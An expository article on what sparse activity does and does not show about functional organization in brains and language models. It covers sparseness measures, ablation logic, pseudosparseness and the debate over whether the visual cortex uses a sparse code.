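# What sparse activity shows about functional organization in brains and neural networks

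## Sparse activity and the claims people base on it

In brains and artificial neural networks, often only a small share of the units responds strongly to any one input. Neuroscientists and researchers who study how language models produce their output call such activity sparse. In a typical experiment, a researcher shows an animal a picture, or gives a model a sentence, records from thousands of units, and finds that a few per cent are active while the rest are nearly inactive. People can easily conclude from this that the active units are the part of the system that handles that kind of input, such as faces or French. With slightly more extrapolation, they can conclude that the whole system consists of such parts.

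In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that 90% of inputs to one language model of 700 million parameters activated less than 5% of its units. They compared this with the sparse activity of the human brain, which in their account "drives research on functional partitions of the human brain", and asked whether such partitions also emerge in language models. To test the idea, they regrouped units that tend to be active together into blocks and ran only a few blocks for each input. Later claims are often finer-grained. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) cites reports of neurons specific to one language or one task, and *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) examines a claim that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons predict when it will hallucinate, that is, produce a fluent falsehood.

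Some of these claims may well be right, but "active during", "specific to", "predictive of" and "responsible for" are different relations, and a count of active units is direct evidence of only the first.

### Units, activity and ablation

A unit is the smallest item whose activity an experimenter measures separately. In a brain, a unit is a neuron, a cell that sends brief electrical pulses (spikes) down a fibre to other cells. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so its activity usually means the number of spikes it fires in a short window, typically 0.1 to 0.5 seconds. A language model is a program that splits a text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers.

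Most current language models are transformers, which do this arithmetic in a stack of layers. In the standard design, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lay it out, a layer consists of two blocks in succession. Each block takes in a running list of numbers for every token, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The attention block carries information from one token to another. The feed-forward block, or MLP, treats each token by itself, and most of what people say about "neurons" in language models concerns this block. With h for the incoming list, it computes

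W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ are constants. W₁ turns h into a much longer list, σ acts on every number in that longer list separately, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length. Each number that comes out of σ is the activity of one unit. If σ is the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, a unit is exactly silent whenever its weighted sum of inputs falls below zero. The coordinates of the residual stream count as units too. No step in the model handles those one at a time, as σ does in the feed-forward block, so there is less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything on its own.

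In the brain, "layer" refers to one of the sheets of cells stacked in the cortex. A transformer's layer is more like a cortical area, such as the primary visual cortex, which receives signals from earlier stages and sends its own to later ones.

Ablation means disabling units to see what changes. In a brain, surgery or a stroke destroys tissue permanently (a lesion), or cooling, a drug or light silences it temporarily (an inactivation). In an artificial network, the experimenter overwrites the units' activity with a reference value and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The effect is the score on some task with the units intact minus the score with their activity overwritten.

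The effect of ablating a unit depends on the reference value it is set to. If a unit's activity stays near 5 on every input, setting it to zero gives the later layers a value that never occurs in normal operation, while setting it to 5 changes almost nothing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use mean ablation, which freezes each ablated unit at its average activity over the training text.

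### Three things called sparse

Activation sparsity, the kind in the opening example, means that most units are silent or nearly silent on a given input. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that current models mostly use activation functions smoother than ReLU. These functions do not yield exact zeros, so researchers have to decide how close to zero counts as silent.

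Weight sparsity means that many connections are missing. A missing connection, recorded as a zero in the weight table, stays missing whatever the input, whereas the set of silent units changes from one input to the next. Hunter, Spracklen and Ahmad (2021) note in *Two Sparsities Are Better Than One* that neurons in the brain are sparse in both respects. If nine in ten of a layer's weights are zero and nine in ten of its inputs are zero, then on average only one multiplication in a hundred gives a nonzero result. But a network can also have much of one kind of sparsity and little of the other. In the sparsest models that Gao and colleagues train, about one weight in a thousand and one activation in four are nonzero. A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its blocks on each token, but nearly all of its weights are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class it as dense in weights.

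A sparse dictionary is a different sort of thing, because here the sparsity belongs to a description that an analyst has made. The analyst takes the recorded activity h and rewrites it as a sum

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

in which the φs are directions from a long learned list and nearly all of the αs are zero. The usual tool in language-model research is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns both the list and the sums. The list is normally longer than h itself: *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the result as a "higher-dimensional sparse space".

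Such a description can be sparse even when the underlying activity is not. Suppose a network has two units, both with activity 3. Described unit by unit, its state has two nonzero terms. If the list of directions includes (1, 1), the same state can be written as 3 × (1, 1), a single term. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out more generally that an invertible linear change of coordinates can greatly alter how sparse a code looks, even though it loses no information.

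Some of the confusion is historical. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) connects sparse dictionaries with the work of Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain the response properties of cells in the visual cortex. By "sparse coding" they meant a theory of how a system encodes its inputs efficiently. In *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* (2019), Beyeler, Rounds and colleagues warn that a brain area in which few neurons fire does not necessarily follow that scheme, and they attribute part of the confusion to the number of definitions in use.

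### Local, sparse and dense codes

How much a low count of active units reveals about specialists depends on the code. For units that are either on or off, Foldiak and Endres place codes on a scale by the average fraction of units on at once. Local codes are at the low end. Each item has its own unit or small group of units, as each character has its own key on a keyboard. Local codes are easy to read and items never interfere, but N units can represent at most N items, and nothing learned about one item carries over to a similar one. Dense codes are at the other end, with about half the units on and each item represented by a pattern across the whole population. A hundred units then allow 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, but reading one requires looking at all the units, and two patterns at once blur into each other. Sparse codes lie between these two. If exactly five units in a hundred are on for each item,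 there are about 75 million possible patterns, and each unit takes part in nearly 3.8 million of them, so no unit belongs to any one item even though only 5% are active at any moment.

### Five claims, from a count to a module

What people conclude from sparse activity falls into five claims about the same set of units. Each keeps what came before and adds something.

1. Sparseness: on a given input, only these few units are active.
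2. Selectivity: they respond more to one category of input than to others.
3. Information: their activity allows an observer to infer something about the input or the output.
4. Dependence: without them, some behaviour suffers.
5. Modularity: without them, that behaviour suffers and most others do not.

An observer across the street from a town hall at night can see the desk lamps of a thousand clerks, each lamp on only while its clerk is working. When an application for a marriage licence arrives, twenty lamps come on. The observer now knows that 2% of the clerks are working, and sparseness is only that percentage. The twenty may be the marriage office, or a porter may hand each paper to whichever clerks are free, in which case tomorrow's application will light twenty other lamps.

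Showing that a unit is selective requires comparing its responses to different kinds of input. If, over a month, the observer sees the same twenty lamps come on for marriage licences but seldom for parking fines or building permits, then those lamps don't come on for every kind of paper, as the porter's would. They might still come on for kinds of paper that did not arrive that month. Similarly, a unit tested only with faces and houses may also respond to other things, so calling it a face unit goes beyond the evidence.

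Information turns the question round. Given the lamps, how well can the observer tell what has arrived? This asks for more than selectivity, since a unit that responds to faces ten per cent more strongly on average is selective, though one response from it may settle very little. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, give the question a measure, which they call sensitivity:

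sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature s before observing the response r, and I(s; r) is the amount by which observing r reduces that uncertainty. The measure is 0 when the response provides no information about the feature and 1 when it always determines the feature.

A response with a high value may still track a different feature from the one being studied. Pohl and colleagues imagine researchers looking for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples. If all the ripe apples in the experiment are red and all the unripe ones are green, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Adding a variety that can be ripe while green would let the researchers separate the two. Similarly, if marriage applications in the town hall happened to come in blue envelopes, the twenty clerks might be responding to the colour of the envelope rather than the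 type of application.

The evidence so far comes only from observing activity. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) firmly distinguish associations found this way from causes, and they find that interpretability papers often describe associations in causal terms. Their example is refusal. If activity in some layer predicts whether a model will refuse a harmful request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer may still not compute refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be driving both the activity and the refusal. More observation of the same kind will not separate the two possibilities, but changing the activity might.

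To test whether marriage licences depend on the twenty clerks, somebody sends those clerks home. If they were archivists who filed a copy of each marriage application, the licences still go out, even though the clerks' lamps were selective and informative. The same can happen in brains, where Pohl and colleagues mention areas that merely receive spillover from elsewhere and areas that monitor the person's own behaviour. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) says of language models that "activation preference does not imply functional necessity". Barez and colleagues score necessity as the share of performance that ablation removes. If the town hall issues 100 licences a week and manages 10 without the twenty, the score is 0.9. Barez and colleagues also ask for a control, the loss from ablating an equally large set picked at random, since losing any twenty clerks may slow the town hall down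 a little. Testing whether the twenty are sufficient requires a different experiment, in which they stay and everyone else goes home.

A necessity of 0.9 doesn't show that the twenty people are a marriage office. One of them may keep the official seal, which every document needs before it can leave the building. Showing modularity therefore also requires measuring the town hall's other work. Barez and colleagues score this as specificity, the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If marriage licences fall by 90 a week while fines and permits fall by 5 each, specificity is 90/100, or 0.9. If all three fall by 90 because the keeper of the seal is absent, it is one third. The score depends on which behaviours the experimenter measures. If the town hall also issued birth certificates, and these stopped along with the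 licences, a survey of only licences, fines and permits would make the twenty look like a marriage office when they were really a registry.

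## How sparseness is measured

Published figures for sparseness in the visual cortex vary widely, even though sparseness seems the easiest of the five claims to establish, since it takes only a count of active units. According to *Population sparseness determines strength of Hebbian plasticity for maximal memory lifetime* (2026), the variation may come from differences in recording technique, in the measure used and in what the animals were doing.

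The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each unit and a column for each stimulus, where each entry is the strength of one unit's response to one stimulus. Population sparseness is calculated from a column and is high when few units respond strongly to that stimulus. Lifetime sparseness is calculated from a row and is high when few stimuli make that unit respond strongly. To get a single figure for a brain area or a network, researchers average population sparseness over the columns or lifetime sparseness over the rows.

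### One formula for rows and columns

Neuroscientists often use the Treves–Rolls measure, which Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

S = [1 − (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

For lifetime sparseness, rᵢ is the unit's average response to stimulus i, and n is the number of stimuli. For population sparseness, rᵢ is the response of unit i to a single stimulus, and n is the number of units. Σ is the sum over all n stimuli or units. The fraction inside the square brackets is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses. If all the responses are equal, the fraction is 1 and S is 0. If only one response is nonzero, the fraction is 1/n, its lowest possible value, and dividing by 1 − 1/n makes S equal to 1. With two equal responses and two zeros, the fraction is 1/2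 and S is 2/3. Doubling every response leaves S unchanged.

The older form of the measure is the fraction alone, which Rolls and Treves (2011) call *a* in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*. For a unit that is either on or off, *a* equals the share of stimuli that turn the unit on. The two scales run in opposite directions, so a "sparseness" of 0.1 means a very sparse response on the older scale and a very dense one on the newer scale.

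### Two tables with the same number of active entries

Suppose four units each respond to a different one of four stimuli.

| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Population sparseness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Now suppose unit A responds to everything and the others never respond.

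| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Unit D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Population sparseness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Population sparseness is 1 for every stimulus in both tables, but the active unit identifies the stimulus only in the first. In the second, unit A is active for every stimulus and the other units are always silent. Lifetime sparseness is undefined for the silent units because the formula divides zero by zero, so the average depends on how the researcher treats them. It is 0 if they are left out, and 0.75 if each is assigned a 1 on the grounds that it responds to very little.

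With plain counts, population sparseness and lifetime sparseness always have the same average. Both tables have four active entries out of sixteen, so on average a quarter of the units respond to each stimulus and each unit responds to a quarter of the stimuli. This may be partly why people confused the two. Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) report that earlier experimental and modelling work seemed to treat them as interchangeable, until Ben Willmore and David Tolhurst insisted on distinguishing them in 2001. Willmore and Tolhurst compared several model codes for natural images and found no correlation between population sparseness and a common measure of lifetime sparseness. Codes with very high lifetime sparseness could have rather low population sparseness.

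In *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, Willmore, Bulstrode and Tolhurst (2012) trained 256 model neurons on patches of photographs, with each neuron learning independently. Individually, the neurons came to resemble cells in the visual cortex and responded sparsely. But vertical edges were the most common strong feature in the photographs, so most of the neurons learned to respond to them, and together the 256 neurons covered only four orientations. When the researchers divided each neuron's response by a signal that grew with the activity of the whole population, the neurons spread out over many more orientations. Population sparseness rose slightly, while lifetime sparseness fell slightly.

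### Kurtosis and plain counts

Kurtosis, another common measure, describes the shape of the distribution of responses. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, compute it for one stimulus as

K = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)⁴ / ((N − 1)s⁴) − 3

where N is the number of units, r̄ is their mean response and s is the standard deviation of their responses. The fourth power gives most of the weight to responses far from the mean, so K is high when nearly all units are close to the average and a few are far above it. Subtracting 3 puts the ordinary bell curve at zero.

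K depends heavily on the number of units. When only one unit is active, S is 1 for a population of any size, but K is −1.25 for four units and about 94 for a hundred. K also varied with population size in recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) that Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno reanalysed. It was 2.2 for the responses of 66 neurons to striped patterns and −0.7 for groups of ten neurons from the same data set.

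Background activity also affects the two measures differently. If 99 units fire at a rate of 10 and one fires at 11, K is still about 94, because it depends only on differences from the mean. S is about 0.0001, because all the responses are nearly equal.

Researchers sometimes pool the responses of all neurons to all stimuli before computing kurtosis. Vinje and Gallant did this for V1 and used the result as an estimate of how the population responds. But the pooled kurtosis is the same for both tables above, because they contain the same sixteen numbers in different places.

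The fraction of active units is easier to understand than K or S, but it requires a threshold for what counts as active. If four units have responses of 10, 1, 1 and 1, all four are active with a threshold of 0.5, but only one is with a threshold of 5. S, which needs no threshold, is 0.79. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) reject counting exact zeros in noisy data, because a minute value then counts as much as a large one, and note that a count above a threshold means little unless the threshold is well chosen. They tested fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index, familiar from studies of economic inequality, met them all. One requirement is that adding the same amount to every value should lower the sparsity. This is reasonable for wealth, but for neurons it depends on whether steady background firing should count as part of the response.

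### Background firing, stimuli and time

Rolls and Treves give figures for both ways of treating background firing in neurons of the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to faces. For the same responses to 68 images, the average value of a was 0.65 when calculated from the full firing rate and 0.33 when calculated from only the change from the neuron's spontaneous rate. These averages correspond to S values of 0.36 and 0.68 on Vinje and Gallant's scale.

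The choice of images mattered nearly as much. Rolls and Treves report an a of 0.60, which corresponds to an S of about 0.42, when they use the change from the spontaneous rate and include only the faces in the set. The neurons looked fairly selective across the full set because most of the pictures weren't faces, but they responded to many of the faces. To test whether a unit responds selectively to one person, a researcher therefore needs images of many people, and adding landscapes will only make the unit look more selective.

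Measured sparseness can also depend on the size of the stimulus. Vinje and Gallant showed monkeys short films that imitated what a small part of the eye receives as the gaze moves over a photograph. When the film covered only a neuron's receptive field, the region in which a stimulus can make it fire, lifetime sparseness averaged 0.41. When the film was four times as wide, the average was 0.62, although stimulating the extra area alone could not make the neuron fire. These figures come from responses to single film frames of about 14 milliseconds. Averaging the responses over each fixation, the period of roughly a third of a second for which the gaze stays still, lowered the 0.62 to 0.45 because it smoothed out the bursts that many neurons fired just after each simulated eye movement.

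Even for a single area, the choice of threshold can decide whether the code sounds sparse. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that a natural image activated only 0.5% of V1 cells in awake monkeys, counting cells as active if they reached half the maximum response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes the lifetime sparseness of V1 neurons under natural stimulation as moderate. These descriptions are compatible because a half-maximum count treats all weaker responses as silence, whereas S gives each some weight. The count also leaves out any information in a drop below the background rate, and *Dual-feature selectivity* finds neurons that raise their firing for one feature and lower it for another.

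### Silent cells in the auditory cortex

A conventional metal electrode picks up the spikes of nearby cells, so researchers tend to find the cells that fire often. If 5 cells in 100 respond to a sound and 50 never fire, a researcher who misses those 50 will report that 10% respond.

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, reduced this bias by pressing a glass pipette against one cell at a time in awake rats. They found each cell by the change in electrical resistance when the pipette touched it, without waiting for spikes. The rats heard tones, sweeps, bursts of noise and natural sounds. Every neuron in a given test was recorded with the same set of sounds, so the team could combine the separate recordings to estimate the population's response. Within any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of the neurons raised their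 firing by more than 20 spikes per second. That threshold, which the researchers call arbitrary, amounts to one extra spike per window.

Neurons in this area respond to a broad range of frequencies, so narrow tuning does not explain the 5% figure, although the figure alone might suggest it. Hromádka and colleagues attribute the low percentage to three other causes. Half the neurons showed no significant change in firing to any of the sounds in that analysis. The others often responded only briefly, in one of the three windows during and after a tone. Only about a quarter of the significant responses exceeded the threshold. A neuron could therefore respond to most frequencies and still be quiet most of the time.

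The sparse response was still large in total. Mean firing rose from 4.9 spikes per second before a tone to 7.0 during its first half, although the typical neuron's rate hardly changed. A method that adds up the activity of many cells, such as a brain scan, would detect a strong response but not show how few cells produced it. The most active cells may have been inhibitory interneurons, which dampen the firing of their neighbours. Their spikes were brief and symmetrical, like those of interneurons, though spike shape is a crude way to tell cell types apart.

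Hromádka and colleagues acknowledge that the unresponsive half may include neurons that would fire vigorously to some sound the rats never heard. The glass pipettes also reduced the bias against silent cells but did not eliminate it, because the team included a cell only if it fired at least once. Otherwise, they could not be sure it was a neuron.

### The same few cells every time

The second table above, in which one unit responds to every stimulus, is an extreme case of what Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno call pseudosparseness. They measure it by correlating the whole population's responses to each pair of stimuli and averaging over all pairs. The index is 1 if every stimulus produces the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. It is 1 in the second table and −1/3 in the first, and the first value would approach 0 in a larger table of the same kind. Kurtosis does not distinguish the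 two cases. In a simulation with a hundred units, it was 1.705 whether the index was 0 or 1.

Lehky and colleagues then computed the index for twelve sets of recordings from macaque monkeys, covering areas from V1 at the back of the brain to the frontal eye fields at the front. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey's V1, the neurons that fired most for striped patterns also fired most for natural images, with a correlation of 0.987 between their average responses to the two.

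Background firing may account for much of the high index values. In the researchers' model, neurons had different preferences and also different spontaneous rates. Making the spontaneous rates equal lowered the index from 0.737 to 0.328. A narrow range of stimuli raised the index, and some of the highest values in the monkeys came from tests with only eight stimuli. Neurons with a high index may still distinguish stimuli, since a small change on top of a high, steady rate can be informative. The index also fit what each area is thought to handle. It was lower for shapes than for locations in a temporal area associated with recognizing objects, and lower for locations in a parietal area associated with space.

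Lehky and colleagues conclude that researchers should reconsider earlier reports of sparse coding. Their results apply most directly to studies that measured only how unequally cells responded to each stimulus. Sparseness measured this way can be high even when the same few cells respond most strongly to every stimulus.

### Exact zeros and thresholds in artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so they avoid the problem of missed cells, and they can use the same formulas. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies Vinje and Gallant's S to a model of a motion-sensitive brain area, separately across units and across stimuli. But whether a unit counts as active still depends on the activation function σ.

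With ReLU, a researcher can measure sparseness by counting zeros. The smoother function SiLU, σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), gives −0.27 for an input of −1 and −0.03 for an input of −5, so its output gets close to zero but almost never reaches it. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that 94.8% of activations were exactly zero with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU. Many of the ReLU units had incoming weights very close to zero, so they barely responded to any text. Like the silent units in the second table, they raise population sparseness on every input without helping to tell one input from another.

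SiLU also causes a problem for S because its outputs can be negative, and S is meant for responses that are never negative, such as firing rates. For the activities 1, −1, 1 and −1, the mean is zero and S is 1.33, above its intended maximum of 1. Taking absolute values first solves the problem and gives an S of 0, because all four units are then equally active.

One way to compare activation functions is to measure the share of units whose input to σ is negative, as *Bug or Feature²* (2026) does. For ReLU this is the same as the share of units that output zero, but a SiLU unit with an input of −1 would count as inactive even though it outputs −0.27. Other researchers set the sparsity themselves. In *SGA-Sparse* (2026), k of the n units in a feed-forward block stay on for each token and the rest are set to zero, so the sparsity is 1 − k/n. A sparsity of 90% is then a setting the experimenters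 chose, and the only finding is how well the model performs with it.

How sparse a unit in a language model appears depends on the length of text over which its activity is counted, just as it depends on the length of the time window for a neuron in a brain. A unit that is active on a random 5% of tokens is sparse when measured token by token, but it will be active at least once in over 99% of 100-token passages.

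Szatkowski and colleagues base the threshold on the model's performance. They define critical sparsity as the highest share of activations that they can set to zero before performance drops by more than 1%. This gives "nearly silent" a practical meaning, but measuring it requires changing the activity as well as recording it. Like a specificity score, the result also depends on which tests the researchers run.

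## Why activity is sparse: a coding principle or a by-product

Only 5% of the neurons in a brain area might respond to a sound because evolution or learning favoured sparse activity, which uses less energy and may keep memories from interfering with one another. Sparse activity could also be a by-product of selectivity. A neuron that responds only to a narrow feature will be quiet most of the time, because most stimuli lack that feature, and a population of such neurons will look sparse even if low activity brings no benefit. The same value of S fits both explanations. Researchers have tried to decide between them with theory, models that learn from photographs, recordings from animals and, in fruit flies, experiments that make a sparse code denser.

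### Saving spikes and separating memories

The physiologist Horace Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, asked what sensory relays do, meaning the places where neurons hand on signals from the sense organs. He proposed that they reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy, in the sense he took from information theory, is the unused share of a channel's capacity:

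redundancy = 1 − H/(CT)

Here H is the average information in a message, T is the message's duration and C is the most information the channel can carry per second. A relay that preserves H can reduce redundancy only by lowering C. In Barlow's simplified scheme only the average firing rate can vary, so reducing redundancy means using fewer spikes. Common inputs should then produce few spikes and rare inputs many.

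Barlow illustrated this with two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres, X and Y. Suppose that in 100 short intervals, neither input fires in 80, A fires alone in 10, both fire in 8 and B fires alone in 2. The inputs use 28 spikes. The outputs can distinguish the same four cases with 22 spikes if both stay silent in the most common case, X alone fires for A alone, Y alone fires for A and B together, and both fire in the rarest case, B alone. X then fires whenever exactly one of the two inputs fires. It responds this way only because the code saves spikes, but a physiologist who tested A and B separately would not understand what X responds to.

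A code that uses more cells can need fewer spikes. Twenty on-off cells are enough to distinguish about a million situations, but on average ten of them are on. With a million cells, one for each situation, a single spike is enough. Barlow found it "amusing to speculate" that the brain might come close to this at its highest level. If a million cells produced one spike between them every tenth of a second, each would fire about once a day. Later, in *Single Units and Sensation*, Barlow made it a dogma that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons.

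Barlow eventually gave up part of his original argument. The two human optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, whereas V1 alone probably has about a billion neurons. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) reasoned that capacity therefore probably increases on the way to the cortex, and that redundancy must increase too, because no new information comes in. Compression also tends to produce dense codes, in which every cell is active for many different inputs. These codes are bad for learning because an animal has to estimate how often things occur, and no cell can keep a separate count of one input. Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin analysed a simple model in which reliable counts of a million inputs would need about a million cells, although twenty are enough to tell the inputs apart.

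Barlow's revised view favours keeping few neurons active, but not having few neurons in total. Spikes in the cortex use a lot of energy, which is a separate reason to keep few neurons active. But an energy limit restricts how many spikes a population fires without determining which neurons fire them. For example, a population in which the same unit responds to every stimulus uses as much energy as one in which each stimulus has its own unit.

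The argument from memory is more specific about which neurons should fire, because sparseness helps keep memories separate only if different stimuli activate different cells. Suppose an animal receives a shock while smelling an odour, and learning changes the output connections of the active cells. A second odour will trigger the memory to the extent that it activates the same cells. If each odour activates a random fraction *a* of N cells, two odours will share about a²N active cells. With 1,000 cells and *a* at 5%, each odour activates 50 cells and two odours share two or three. With *a* at 50%, each activates 500 and they share 250.

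### Learning a sparse code from photographs

Many cells in V1, called simple cells, respond best to an edge or bar at one position, one orientation and one scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a demand for sparseness could account for these preferences. Their model describes a small patch of a photograph, I, as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, where each weight aᵢ is the activity of one unit. It minimizes a cost with two terms:

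E = Σ(I − Σaᵢφᵢ)² + λΣ log(1 + aᵢ²)

The first term sums the squared reconstruction errors over all pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, up to a scaling constant, and λ sets its weight. For the same total squared activity, the penalty is lower when fewer units are active. Two units with activity 1 give a penalty of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, whereas one unit with activity √2 gives log 3, about 1.10. Olshausen and Field also tried other penalties, including the sum of absolute activities, and obtained similar results.

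They began with 192 random patterns of 16 × 16 pixels and took patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. For each patch, the program held the patterns fixed and adjusted the activities until the cost function was close to its minimum. After every 100 patches, it changed the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, and it changed those of the most active units most. It also adjusted the strength of each pattern to keep the units' activities equally variable. The patterns settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

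By then most of the patterns looked like short edges or bars, each confined to a small part of the patch and with its own orientation and scale. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields of simple cells, and their range of scales was reasonably close to that of the cells. The kurtosis of the activities had risen from 7 to 20, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. The initial value of 7 was measured with random patterns, so the penalty made activity fairly sparse before the model had learned anything about photographs.

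The resemblance shows that accurate reconstruction and a penalty on activity are together sufficient to produce the main spatial properties of simple cells, but not that the cortex applies such a penalty. Olshausen and Field built the penalty into the model, and they thought that several other learning methods then available might give similar results. The outcome also depends heavily on the training images. When they trained the model on artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they used a few striped gratings, it learned gratings. They wrote that the edges should not be surprising, because natural images contain similar structures.

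A match between individual units and individual cells is also weak evidence that the populations match, as the narrow range of orientations in Willmore and colleagues' model showed. The 1996 model did not explain other properties, such as the preference of some simple cells for one direction of motion.

In the model, an ancestor of today's sparse autoencoders, all units do the same kind of work rather than forming groups with separate functions. A unit for a vertical edge contributes to pictures of trees as readily as to pictures of fences.

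### Ferrets, rats and the search for active sparsification

Recordings from V1 usually show high sparseness, but without a comparison it is hard to tell whether a value is high enough to support the theory. In *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, Berkes, White and Fiser therefore studied how sparseness changes, looking for a process that makes activity sparser than the input alone would.

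In sparse-coding models, different combinations of units can often reconstruct the same image, so the models need a way to choose among them. For example, if the activities of two units must satisfy x₁ + 1.3x₂ = 2, then 1 and 0.77 approximately work, but so do 0 and 1.54, which need only one active unit. This situation is common when the units' patterns overlap, as they do in a code with more patterns than the input has dimensions. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) calls such a code overcomplete. Connections between the units let them compete, so that one unit accounts for a feature and the others stay inactive.

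Berkes and colleagues drew two predictions from this. Activity in V1 should become sparser as an animal gains visual experience, and less sparse if the connections between neurons weaken. Both predictions held in their version of the model, which had 48 units.

To test the effect of experience, they recorded from V1 in 15 ferrets aged 29 to 151 days, from eye opening to adulthood, while the animals watched 25 minutes of film. Lifetime sparseness, population sparseness and the share of inactive units all fell with age (rank correlations of −0.65, −0.75 and −0.79, respectively), while the neurons' activity became more interdependent.

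To test the effect of connections, they recorded 39 units in three adult rats, awake and under four levels of the anaesthetic isoflurane. Earlier studies had suggested that low doses leave the visual input to the cortex mostly intact but disrupt signals within the cortex and from higher areas. The rats saw a film shot with a head-mounted camera by a person walking through woods. All three measures rose with the dose, whereas the model predicted a fall. A complete loss of visual input to the cortex probably did not cause the rise, because a flashing light still produced a clear cortical response under anaesthesia, with no significant change in the signal-to-noise ratio.

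Anaesthesia reduced background firing, which alone can raise S. But the share of inactive units also rose, and Berkes and colleagues calculated that share in a way that a constant background does not affect. Their electrodes also picked up several cells at once, which makes activity look less sparse than it is. They argue that this does not matter for comparisons, but in the ferrets that holds only if each electrode picked up roughly the same number of cells at every age.

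Berkes and colleagues conclude that the high sparseness reported for V1 is most likely a side effect of the neurons' selectivity, or an overestimate caused by anaesthesia in many earlier studies. They still consider efficient coding plausible in the retina, which has to send its output through the narrow optic nerve.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that the prediction about experience depends on the network's starting conditions. Their model, SAILnet, has 250 spiking neurons that inhibit one another and each adjust their firing threshold to maintain a target average rate. They trained it twice on natural images, changing only the starting conditions. Sparseness fell during learning when the initial thresholds were high and inhibition was strong, and rose when both were lower. Both runs ended at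 similar levels of sparseness, with receptive fields like those in monkey V1.

Zylberberg and DeWeese found the same with Olshausen and Field's original program. Sparseness fell when they started it with faint random patterns and rose when they started it with strong ones. Faint patterns require large activities to reconstruct an image, and the penalty increases with activity, so units that would improve the reconstruction only a little stay nearly silent. As the patterns become stronger, more units become active.

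The decline in ferrets therefore doesn't rule out a sparse code in the adult, and an increase would have been weak evidence for one. The reply is a weaker explanation of the results in rats, because the rats were adults and their starting conditions are irrelevant to the difference between waking and anaesthesia. The conclusion from the rats depends mainly on whether isoflurane disrupts the cortex as Berkes and colleagues assume.

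### The cost to generalization

The small overlap that protects memories can also be a disadvantage. An animal that falls ill after eating one kind of berry would benefit from avoiding similar berries. Much of what it learned about one berry will apply to another if the patterns for the two share half their cells, but very little will if they share 5%.

Spanne and Jörntell (2015), in *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, consider this loss of generalization especially serious. In a statement from Lund University, Jörntell called the ability to generalize "the most important property for learning". A sparse code could reduce the problem if similar items overlapped more than unrelated ones, but it would then lose some of the separation that makes it attractive for memory.

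Spanne and Jörntell also argue that the brain can get fast learning and a large memory by other means, such as silent synapses and inhibitory interneurons. A silent synapse is a connection that exists but passes on no signal. If most of a cell's incoming connections are silent, the cell can respond to a small part of the population even when the population as a whole is very active. In Hunter and colleagues' terms, this is closer to sparse weights than to sparse activity.

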